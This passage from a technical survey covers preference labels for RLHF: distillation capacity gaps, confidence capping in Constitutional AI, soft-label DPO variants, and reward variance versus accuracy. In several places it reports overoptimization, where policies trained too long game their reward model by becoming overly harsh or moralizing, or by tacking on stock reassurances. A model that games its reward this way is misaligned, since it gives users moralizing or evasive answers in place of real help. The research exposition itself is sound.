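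Busbridge and colleagues also found that longer distillation improves the student. But with enough data, a student did at least as well by learning directly from the text, and better unless its teacher was ideally matched to it. They are unsure why Beyer and colleagues reached a different conclusion. The possible reasons they list include that Beyer's students saw the same images many times, while their own mostly saw new text, and that predicting a word involves many more options than classifying an image.

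### Written reasoning and imperfect teachers

More recent studies have looked for the capacity gap when a student learns from a teacher's written reasoning instead of its probabilities. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts earlier findings that the strongest teacher isn't always the best in this setting, but questions whether the usual evaluations reflect how people would use these models. It also warns that analyses based on full probabilities don't carry over straightforwardly to training on text. Geng and colleagues' Tülu 3 experiments are a counterexample of sorts, because an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate other models' answers kept improving as the size of those models increased to 72 billion parameters.

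All of these experiments concern teachers that are too good. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, examine the opposite problem, a teacher that misses part of the task. Let $t_0$ be the correct function, $t$ the teacher and $s$ the student. They compare the student's imitation error with its true error:

$$E_{ts} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t-s)^2\big], \qquad E_{t_0 s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-s)^2\big]$$

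In their model, the correct answer depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. They prove that making this factor more important raises the student's true error but leaves its learning and imitation error unchanged. This follows almost directly from the setup, because the student receives no information about the missing factor. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, it has the same true error as the teacher.

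The distinction is useful for preference labels because the two problems call for opposite remedies. If a reward model can't imitate its labeler, a smaller labeler might do as well or better. If it can, but both overlook a dangerous dose in a medical answer, only a better labeler or some other source of information will help. High agreement between the reward model and the labeler rules out only the first problem.

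### What changes with one verdict per pair

A distillation teacher with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens supplies about 1.3 million probabilities for a 40-token summary, whereas a labeler gives one number for two summaries.

The policy is also not the labeler's student in the usual sense, because reinforcement learning does not require it to reproduce the labeler's outputs. It can even be much larger than the labeler. For example, Tao and Li used a 125-million-parameter labeler to train a 13-billion-parameter policy.

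Training the reward model on the labeler's preferences is the step that resembles distillation. With soft labels, the reward model's loss is the ordinary distillation loss with two options, "first answer" and "second answer". DPO has a similar step, but the policy itself fits the labels. Three differences still make it risky to apply the capacity-gap results directly.

One is the amount of data. In the worked example above, nearly all of the student's shortfall comes from its limited size, which contributes 4.87 to the sum inside $H$, while its limited data contributes less than 0.001. A reward model, by contrast, has more than enough parameters to memorize 92,000 verdicts, but those verdicts may be too few for it to learn how the labeler decides.

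Hard labels are another difference. Busbridge and colleagues fitted their formula to students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Students trained only on the teacher's most likely token became overconfident, and more training made this worse.

The reward model also gets less information than the labeler, because it scores each answer alone while the labeler compares two side by side. Suppose a labeler prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of individual scores can reproduce all three preferences, however large the reward model is.

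### A labeler too strong for its reward model

An invented example shows what a capacity gap might look like at this step. Suppose a small reward model can tell which of two answers is clearer but not which is correct. A small labeler with a similar limitation picks the clearer answer in 90% of pairs. A large labeler also checks correctness, so it picks the clearer answer in only 70%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model trained on the small labeler's verdicts learns to score the clearer answer 2.2 points higher, while one trained on the large labeler's verdicts learns to score it 0.85 points higher. Both rank the clearer answer first. The large labeler's knowledge of what is correct reaches the reward model only as noise, much as the student in the regression example could not use the better teacher's extra patterns.

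With the same KL penalty, the smaller score difference would move the policy less, though a developer could lower the penalty to compensate. The noise would matter more if labels were scarce. By the earlier arithmetic for random mistakes, the reward model would need about four times as many pairs, $(0.8/0.4)^2$, to learn the preference for clarity equally well. So a stronger labeler could produce a worse reward model from a small dataset but an equally good one from a large dataset. In this example, the labeler's excess ability would usually be wasted and would less often cause harm.

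The experiments on AI labelers fit that picture but don't establish it. In Google's PaLM 2 experiment, the reward model was always the smallest size, XS, and it was clearly more accurate when trained on the large labeler's verdicts than on XS's own. The stronger labeler therefore didn't produce a worse reward model, but with only two labelers compared, we can't tell whether a medium one would have done better than both.

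Tao and Li's results don't show a decline either. Their policy scored about the same with the smallest trained labeler as with one 64 times larger. It scored lower with GPT-4's labels, but GPT-4 hadn't been trained on the human choices, and that is a simpler explanation for the lower score than a capacity gap.

Neither experiment measured a capacity gap, because neither varied the sizes of the labeler and its student together. A direct test would have labelers of many sizes judge the same pairs, train reward models of several sizes on each labeler's verdicts, and compare the reward models' choices with human choices. If there were a capacity gap, a reward model's accuracy would rise and then fall as the labeler grew, and larger reward models would peak with larger labelers. If accuracy instead leveled off at the same labeler size for every reward model, it would be more likely that the labels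 had stopped improving.

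## Constitutional AI and the entropy of soft labels

A labeler's confidence can affect training separately from its accuracy. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the labeler reasoned before choosing, it assigned such high confidence to its choices that the chatbot trained on them learned to give extreme answers. Capping the confidence at 60% gave better results.

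The team wanted a chatbot that would turn down harmful requests and explain why, without collecting any human labels about harm. They wrote 16 principles in plain English, the "constitution", and used them in two stages. In the first, a model answered a harmful prompt, criticized its answer in light of a principle and rewrote it. For example, when a user wanted to hack into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app, noted that this would invade the neighbor's privacy, and then rewrote its answer to advise against the hacking. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on such revisions. Critiquing an answer before rewriting it made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models.

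The second stage used AI feedback. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI labeler received them as options A and B of a multiple-choice question based on a randomly chosen principle. The labeler's probabilities for "A" and "B" became a soft label. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these harmlessness labels and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness. Crowd workers found the resulting policy more harmless than policies trained on human feedback alone.

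Bai and colleagues tested whether a model could do this labeling on 438 pairs of answers, having already decided which answer in each pair was better. Half the pairs came from an older set on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which had become too easy because models scored well over 90% on it. The new half mostly tested subtler judgments about harmlessness, such as preferring a harmless and helpful answer to an evasive one. Accuracy rose with model size, and reasoning before the verdict improved it significantly for the larger models. Averaging over five samples of reasoning improved accuracy slightly more. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

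When the labeler reasoned first, it usually stated which answer was better before choosing a letter, so the probabilities it gave the letters were close to 0 or 1. Limiting these probabilities to between 20% and 80% seemed to help slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% seemed to help more, but the paper describes these improvements only qualitatively and gives no measurements. When the labeler did not reason first, its unmodified soft labels worked much better than hard ones.

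### What each label asks of the reward model

For a label that gives the first answer a probability of $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model fits this label exactly when the first answer's score is higher by

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Label | Entropy (bits) | Score difference to learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
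| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 6.91 |
| Hard label | 0 | No upper limit |

These differences determine how far the policy moves. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a label of 0.99 multiplies them by 99 and a label of 0.60 by only 1.5.

The reward model in Constitutional AI learned from human choices about helpfulness as well as the AI's harmlessness labels, and the cap applied only to the AI's labels. The cap therefore probably made harmlessness count for less relative to helpfulness. That would fit the milder answers, although the paper doesn't test this. If the reward model had learned only from the AI's labels, a stronger KL penalty could have had much the same effect as the cap.

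A cap also limits the damage from systematic errors. If the labeler always prefers the more moralizing answer with 99% confidence, the reward model learns to add 4.6 points for moralizing without the cap and 0.41 with it. Bai and colleagues saw this kind of overoptimization in policies trained for too long, which became overly harsh or ended most answers to harmful prompts with reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

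Overconfident labels need less correction when the labeler's errors are random. Suppose the labeler is always 99% confident but right only 80% of the time, on pairs that the reward model treats alike. The average label for the better answer is then $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.79$, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.35. A calibrated labeler that gave 0.80 every time would produce a difference of 1.39. The conflicting labels nearly cancel the overconfidence, provided the reward model doesn't memorize individual pairs.

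### Honest uncertainty and flattened labels

The usefulness of soft labels depends on whether the labeler is more uncertain about pairs that really are closer in quality. High entropy alone isn't enough, because a labeler that always answers 0.50 has the highest possible entropy but provides no information about which response is better.

In the invented example below, the first pair contains a refusal and instructions for breaking into a wifi network, and the second contains two refusals that differ only in wording.

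| Labels | Instructions or refusal | Two similar refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a labeler with honest uncertainty | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| The same, capped at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| The same, with log-odds divided by 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| From an overconfident labeler | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same, capped at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The labels in the last row have higher average entropy than those in the first, but they don't show which pair is close. The cap did no harm there, because the overconfident labeler had not distinguished the pairs. Capping calibrated labels does more harm, because it makes a pair with a true label of 0.65 look like one with 0.98.

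Dividing all the log-odds by the same number, called a temperature, shrinks the score differences but keeps their proportions. With a temperature of ten, a reward model that fits the smaller differences perfectly leads to the same policy as the original scores would with a KL penalty ten times as strong.

Even an honest 0.60 is ambiguous. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise level $q$:

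$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

A difference of 0.41 with $q = 1$ and a difference of 0.82 with $q = 2$ both give a label of 0.60. The first might come from a pair of similar answers, and the second from a pair that differs more, but on a question where people's judgments vary more. A reward model can't distinguish these cases from a single label.

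### Why true probabilities are easier to learn from

In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) argue that the ideal teacher gives the true probability of each label. If 60% of people prefer the first of two summaries, the ideal label is $p = 0.60$, and one person's verdict is a noisy estimate of it. The variance of a single verdict is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for this pair and about 0.01 for a pair on which 99% agree. Replacing verdicts with true probabilities therefore removes the most noise from pairs on which people are closely divided.

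Real teachers only estimate those probabilities. Let $R$ be a student's true average loss and $\tilde R$ the loss measured on $N$ examples with the teacher's labels. Menon and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[p_t^\top \ell\big] + O\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|p_t - p^*\|\Big)^2$$

where $p_t$ is the teacher's estimate, $p^*$ the true probabilities and $\ell$ the student's loss for each possible label. More examples shrink the first term but not the second. They caution that the bound may be loose. It also assumes that the teacher and the student learned from different examples.

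One of their tests is close to preference labeling because it has two classes. They distorted the true probabilities without changing which class was more likely, so every teacher had the same accuracy on hard choices, the usual measure of a labeler. At one extreme, a true 0.80 became 0.97, and at the other it became 0.51. Students did best with the undistorted probabilities and worse with distortion in either direction.

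In the other test, Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers with 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100 and used each to teach an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less reliable. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. Less reliable teacher probabilities could therefore explain the capacity gap without assuming that the student is too small to copy its teacher.

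Exact probabilities can also be far more useful than hard labels. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that, in two-class problems with linear models, a student trained on soft labels can reach zero expected error with a finite number of examples. For example, if a labeler's score is a weighted sum of ten features, each exact soft label gives one equation for the ten weights, so ten suitable pairs determine them completely. A hard label, or a soft label that has hit the cap, gives only the sign of the score.

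### Smoothing can improve a teacher and hurt its student

Capping labels that are all near 0 or 1 amounts to label smoothing, an older technique for training classifiers. It replaces a hard label $y$ with

$$y(1-\alpha) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.8$, the correct one gets 0.60.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing can make a model more accurate but a worse teacher. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with hard labels and dropout (another way to prevent overfitting) had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

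Smoothing also made classifiers better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. On CIFAR-100, it cut the average mismatch from 0.150 to 0.024. So a teacher can be well calibrated on average and still have lost information its student needs. Müller and colleagues trace the loss to the probabilities of the wrong classes. These normally differ from one picture to the next, but smoothing trains the teacher to treat all wrong classes alike.

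Later work disputes how general the harm is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that students of smoothed teachers were about as accurate as other students, or more accurate. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) tries to reconcile the two results and finds that a smoothed teacher makes distillation ineffective at higher temperatures.

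There is better agreement that a good teacher does more than smooth labels. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that label smoothing helps a language model most on words that are easy to predict, where the model tends to be overconfident, while distillation from a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher helped most on words that are hard to predict.

### Labels that fit the student's view of the data

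Some labels are also easier for a particular student to learn. Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, measure this with

$$Y^\top K^{-1} Y$$

where $Y$ lists the labels on a scale from −1 to 1 and $K$ is a table of how similar the student treats each two examples as being. Suppose there are two examples with a similarity of 0.9. If both have the label 1, the complexity is about 1.05. If one has 1 and the other −1, it is 20, because the student must learn to separate things that look almost the same to it.

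Softening every label from 1 to 0.2 on this scale, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60, divides the complexity by 25. But Harutyunyan and colleagues' bound on the student's error depends on the square root of the complexity, divided by the student's margin, which is how clearly it separates the classes. The square root and the margin both shrink fivefold, so the bound doesn't improve. A teacher helps more when its labels change gradually between examples that the student treats as similar.

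A verdict that depends on an error the reward model can't detect is complex in this sense. A softer label would be easier to fit but would not train the reward model to detect the error.

### A preference label has no other wrong answers

Several explanations of why large teachers distill poorly depend on there being many classes. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) compared small and large image classifiers in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*. The large classifiers gave the wrong classes more similar probabilities than the small ones did, but ranked them in much the same order. Increasing the differences between these probabilities improved the students of large teachers.

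This mechanism can't carry over directly to a choice between two answers. The one wrong option always has probability $1-p$, so there are no differences among wrong options for a larger labeler to blur.

The same limit applies to the remedy in *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Distillation* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that larger networks are more confident and that small students shouldn't have to copy this confidence. On CIFAR-100, a 20-layer student scored 69.5% without a teacher, 70.7% with ordinary distillation from a 56-layer teacher, and 72.1% when both models' outputs were rescaled to remove differences in overall confidence. With 100 classes, the teacher's rescaled outputs still show which classes resemble each other, but with two answers they would show only which one the teacher chose, which is a hard label.

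Soft labels can still help with two options, but probably less. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this by merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into two groups of 50 and training students with a 56-layer teacher. A higher temperature makes the labels softer.

| Student and task | No teacher | Temperature 1 | Temperature 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, 100 classes | 47.3% | 50.1% | 59.9% |
| LeNet, 2 groups | 71.5% | 72.4% | 73.6% |
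| ResNet-20, 100 classes | 67.7% | 68.2% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-20, 2 groups | 75.8% | 76.1% | 77.1% |

The best gain for LeNet, a simple older design, fell from 12.6 points to 2.1. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ in difficulty, but it suggests that most of the benefit of soft labels in ordinary classification comes from the wrong classes, and that preference labels lack that benefit.

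### Are larger labelers better calibrated?

The remaining question for preference labels is whether the single number is right. A labeler is well calibrated if people choose the first answer in 70% of the pairs it labels 0.70. Larger labelers should be more confident because they are more accurate, so their labels are harmful only if their confidence grows faster than their accuracy.

Bai and colleagues found that their 52-billion-parameter labeler, which had been trained only to predict text, gave reasonably well-calibrated probabilities when it did not reason first. Modern judges have usually had further training, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes them as systematically overconfident.

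The accuracy of a judge's probabilities depends heavily on how they are obtained. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two methods on 490 pairs. Reading the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B", as Bai and colleagues did, gave an average error of 0.27, while asking the judge to write down a probability gave 0.12. When A's chance of winning was about 3% by the first method, A won 31% of the time. The written probabilities were also inaccurate in places, and answers with a stated chance of 69% won only 46% of the time.

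Evidence on the effect of size is weak and mixed. *PRECISE* (2026) rates Claude 3 Sonnet as somewhat better calibrated than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku at judging search results. But it checks whether relevant results score near 1 and irrelevant ones near 0, which rewards confident accuracy rather than scores that reflect real uncertainty. In *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), which concerns rating scores instead of choices between answers, the gaps between small judges and two much larger ones did not simply follow size. A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model had gaps in average error of 0.57 and 0.69, while a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had gaps of only 0.08 and 0.20. However, the Qwen model's output was unusable up to 20% of the time, which may have distorted its result.

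The clearest evidence that size can harm calibration therefore comes from image classifiers that became less reliable as they got deeper, and these are very different from language models comparing answers. Nobody has shown whether larger labelers are generally better calibrated or only more confident.

Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix, at least on average. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) took the difference between the scores a judge gave two answers, multiplied it by a constant fitted to human choices, and converted the result into a probability. For seven of eight judges, the average calibration error was then between 0.027 and 0.058. A developer with some human labels could probably correct a large labeler's overconfidence this way instead of switching to a smaller one. However, rescaling can't make the labeler's scores better at distinguishing close pairs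 from clear ones.

### Soft labels in DPO

Standard DPO has no use for any of this, because it keeps only the choice. The simplest way to restore the probability is conservative DPO, which puts the policy's implicit score difference into the soft-label loss for reward models. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes an alternative, geometric DPO, which multiplies that difference by the label's strength:

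$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,h\big)\big]$$

Here $y_1$ is the answer the labeler prefers, and $p$ is the probability the labeler gives it, from 0.5 to 1. As in standard DPO, $h$ is the policy's implicit score for $y_1$ minus its score for the other answer. The table shows how hard each method pushes the policy toward $y_1$ at the start of training ($h=0$) and after the policy has moved toward $y_1$ ($h=2$). A negative number means a push back toward the other answer.

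| Method | Label 0.99, start | Label 0.99, later | Label 0.60, start | Label 0.60, later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.28 |
| Geometric DPO | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The three methods barely differ when labels are confident. With a label of 0.60, conservative DPO trains toward a difference of 0.41 and pushes the difference back down if it grows larger. Geometric DPO continues to push toward the better answer, but less strongly.

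Whether conservative or geometric DPO is better depends on the goal. Conservative DPO matches the labeler's probabilities more closely, but users see a policy's answers, not its probabilities. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, conservative DPO reproduced the training data so well that its most likely action was a poor one that was common in the data. Geometric DPO favored better actions. In experiments on summaries, dialogue and planning with soft labels from PaLM 2 L, geometric averaging also produced better answers than hard labels. The gains were largest when most labels were only moderately confident, and conservative DPO did poorly there.

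Khorasani and colleagues use strength ratings from annotators instead of a labeler's probabilities. Their method requires a larger score difference when the preference is stronger, and adjusts for how noisy each prompt seems to be. A version that also corrects for length beat ordinary DPO in 68% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 65% on another, as judged by a Skywork reward model. This version changes several things at once, so the figures don't show how much the strength ratings contributed.

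Label entropy can't explain why labeler size mattered so little in the experiments by Tao and Li and by Geng and colleagues, since both teams trained their policies on hard labels. Google's PaLM 2 experiment used soft labels, but L's labels still produced the more accurate reward model, so any overconfidence in them did not cancel out L's advantage in accuracy.

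## Accurate reward models that teach slowly

In Google's PaLM 2 experiment, labels from the large labeler produced a clearly more accurate reward model but a policy that was hardly any better. One possible reason is that a reward model can rank answers correctly and still give the policy's usual answers such similar scores that reinforcement learning barely changes the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen even with a perfectly accurate reward model, and also tests the idea on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

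### Ranking answers and separating them

Accuracy here is the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as their true quality. It depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the distances between them. For a prompt $x$ and policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the policy writes independently. Answers that the policy almost never writes hardly affect this number.

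In an invented example, a prompt has three possible answers. C is the best and A the worst.

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Score from an accurate model | Score from a less accurate model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0.51 | 1 |
| C | Almost never | 1 | 0.5 |

The accurate model orders all three pairs correctly. The less accurate one puts B above C, so it gets only two right. But its reward variance is 0.25, which is 10,000 times the accurate model's 0.000025.

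To see how this affects training, take the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number per answer. A higher number makes that answer more likely. Reinforcement learning changes the number for answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. For B, this is $0.5 \times 0.005 = 0.0025$ with the accurate model and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ with the less accurate one. The policy therefore learns to prefer B to A 100 times more slowly from the accurate model. C's score is far above average, but its rate is close to zero because the policy almost never writes it.

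With exact gradients, unlimited time and no KL penalty, the accurate model would eventually lead the policy to C, while the less accurate one would leave it at B. Real training stops much sooner and uses only answers the policy writes. With the KL penalty Razin and colleagues used, $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy would write B only 55% of the time under the accurate model (leaving C aside) and almost always under the less accurate one.

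### What the theorems prove

The first theorem covers language models in general. It concerns the time $t$ that training needs to raise any measure of the answers, including their true quality, by a fixed amount:

$$t \;\ge\; c\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the policy before training, the average is over the training prompts, and $c$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. In the example, the two bounds differ by a factor of $10{,}000^{1/3} \approx 22$. For the simple policy with one number per answer, the proof gives an exponent of $-1/2$, so the bounds differ by a factor of 100, which matches the difference in speed calculated above.

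The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each training step, is nearly zero when reward variance is low. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are also small in this case, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. Without this second result, a small initial gradient would not guarantee slow training.

This is only a lower bound, so it proves that low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. The constant $c$ also shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length, so the bound is probably too loose to predict the number of training steps.

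The second theorem applies only to the simple kind of policy. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which true quality takes arbitrarily long to improve, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it improves quickly. The inaccurate model gives its highest score to one good answer and ranks every pair of other answers in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it would be right on at most 0.2% of pairs. Quality still improves quickly because training needs only one good answer whose score stands out and that the policy already writes fairly often.

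A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At nearly every level, some reward models teach quickly and others slowly, so accurate reward models aren't inherently bad teachers. But the theorem only proves that such models exist. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

A third theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to answer D and another only to answer E. A policy that often writes D but almost never E learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. A policy that often writes E but almost never D learns faster from the second, even if the two policies are equally good on average.

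### What normalizing the scores changes

Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the variance by 10,000 but leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example, this would remove the accurate model's disadvantage in teaching the policy to prefer B to A. Researchers can therefore compare reward variances only after putting the scores on a common scale.

Razin and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 500 prompts and divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation across all 5,000 answers. This sets the total variance to 1, so the reward variance is the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts. For instance, a reward model might give higher scores to all answers to easy questions. The policy can't learn from these differences because it doesn't choose its prompts.

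Other developers normalize the scores separately for each prompt, as the reinforcement learning method GRPO usually does. Suppose the policy writes A twice and B twice. The accurate model's scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51 become −1, −1, 1 and 1, and so do the less accurate model's scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The accurate model is no longer at a disadvantage. But normalization enlarges meaningless differences just as much. If a reward model gives 0.500 and 0.501 to two equally good answers, those scores also become −1 and 1.

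Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that scaling up all the scores did not change the trends. They suggest that when variance is low, noise may dominate a gradient estimated from a few answers, and scaling amplifies that noise too. Their optimizer, Adam, is probably another reason, because it adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a change of scale. The theorems assume plain gradient steps, so they describe these experiments only loosely.

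### Seven ways to train the same policy

The policy in the main experiment was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The researchers treated the scores of a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality and used them to label the training pairs for five new reward models. These differed only in how many of their training pairs contained the policy's own answers and how many contained other models' answers. The researchers also trained the policy directly on ArmoRM's scores, and on a flattened version in which they multiplied the scores for half the prompts by 0.001. Flattening preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt, so accuracy stays perfect.

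| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True quality (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True quality, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

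Training on the flattened scores improved true quality significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. This was nearly certain to happen, since half the prompts gave almost no signal. More surprisingly, in the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised true quality faster than training on true quality itself. Only about a quarter of the variation in ArmoRM's scores was between answers to the same prompt, a smaller share than for any of the five trained models.

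The lead did not last with longer training. True quality leveled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell because of overoptimization, which more accurate reward models usually resist better. Reward models that judged other models' answers well but the policy's own answers poorly were especially prone to overoptimization. With more accurate reward models, the policy also tended to reach a given level of true quality while moving less from its starting point.

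Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, different example answers and a different stand-in for true quality. The table shows how each measure correlates with the improvement after one epoch, across the five trained reward models and the flattened one. "Accuracy" is the average of the two kinds of accuracy in the previous table.

| Setup | Variance and the score used in training | Variance and true quality | Accuracy and true quality | Variance and accuracy averaged, and true quality |
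| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different true quality | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different example answers | 0.66 | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |

Variance predicts well how fast the policy raises the score it trains on, but it predicts true quality much less well. In three of the four setups, variance and accuracy together predict true quality far better than variance alone. All the correlations are imprecise because each setup has only six reward models. The low correlations for accuracy also depend heavily on the flattened model, which the researchers built to be accurate but teach slowly. Among the five trained models in the main experiment, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rose together, so comparing those five can't separate the effects of the two.

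When the researchers rescaled the reward models to have the same average variance, the original variances still predicted how fast the policy raised the score it trained on, with a correlation of 0.94. The average size of the score differences therefore can't fully explain that speed.

### Four public reward models and six policies

A second experiment is closer to what developers do. The researchers took four public reward models with different scores on RewardBench, used each to train six policies, and measured the gain in true quality, again using ArmoRM's scores.

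| Policy | 3B reward model (RewardBench 90.9) | 2B (88.4) | 8B (74.5) | 2B (65.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

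The best reward model varied with the policy, which is possible according to the third theorem. The largest reward model was best only once, and it was no longer the best when the researchers switched to GRPO. But these reward models also differ in training data and base model, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of size.

Benchmark accuracy predicted policy quality better than the paper's argument might suggest. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the best policy in four of six cases, although the differences in the last row are within the noise. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. The reward it assigned rose the most in all six cases, but true quality improved least in four of them and second least in the other two. Among these real reward models, low accuracy was a more obvious problem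 than low variance.

Reward variance was lower under every reward model for the two Instruct models, which had already been through their developer's full training. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it was between 0.26 and 0.34, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for the version trained only on example answers. The Instruct version also improved much less, though it may simply have had less room to improve. A reward model that separates a weak policy's answers well may therefore be worse at separating those of a stronger policy.

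### Does this explain the near-ties between labelers?

Reward variance probably doesn't explain the near-tie by itself. A reward model trained on noisier labels learns smaller score differences, so before normalization a small labeler should produce a reward model with both lower accuracy and lower variance. In the PaLM 2 experiment, that would have widened the gap between the two policies. Variance could explain the near-tie only if the large labeler's reward model separated the policy's summaries less well than the small labeler's did, which can't be determined from the paper's accuracy figures.

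The theorems don't apply at all to the experiments with OPT-125M or the size rule, which used DPO instead of a reward model.

The theorems do explain why a more accurate reward model need not improve the policy by an equal amount. Razin and colleagues cite three papers for this observation, including *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which examined better reward models among other factors that might affect PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method.

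### Varying accuracy alone

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report the stronger result that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They kept the reward model's size and design fixed and varied its accuracy by saving copies at different points in training. Separate reward models judged the relevance (49–69% accurate), factuality (64–77%) and completeness (44–70%) of answers. They used these models to train three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to write long answers to factual questions, and found the same pattern for each size.

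They suggest that highly accurate reward models cause the policy to overfit. Differences in reward variance are another possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. For relevance and completeness, rewards from the best-performing reward model varied more during training than those from the most accurate one, but for factuality they varied less.

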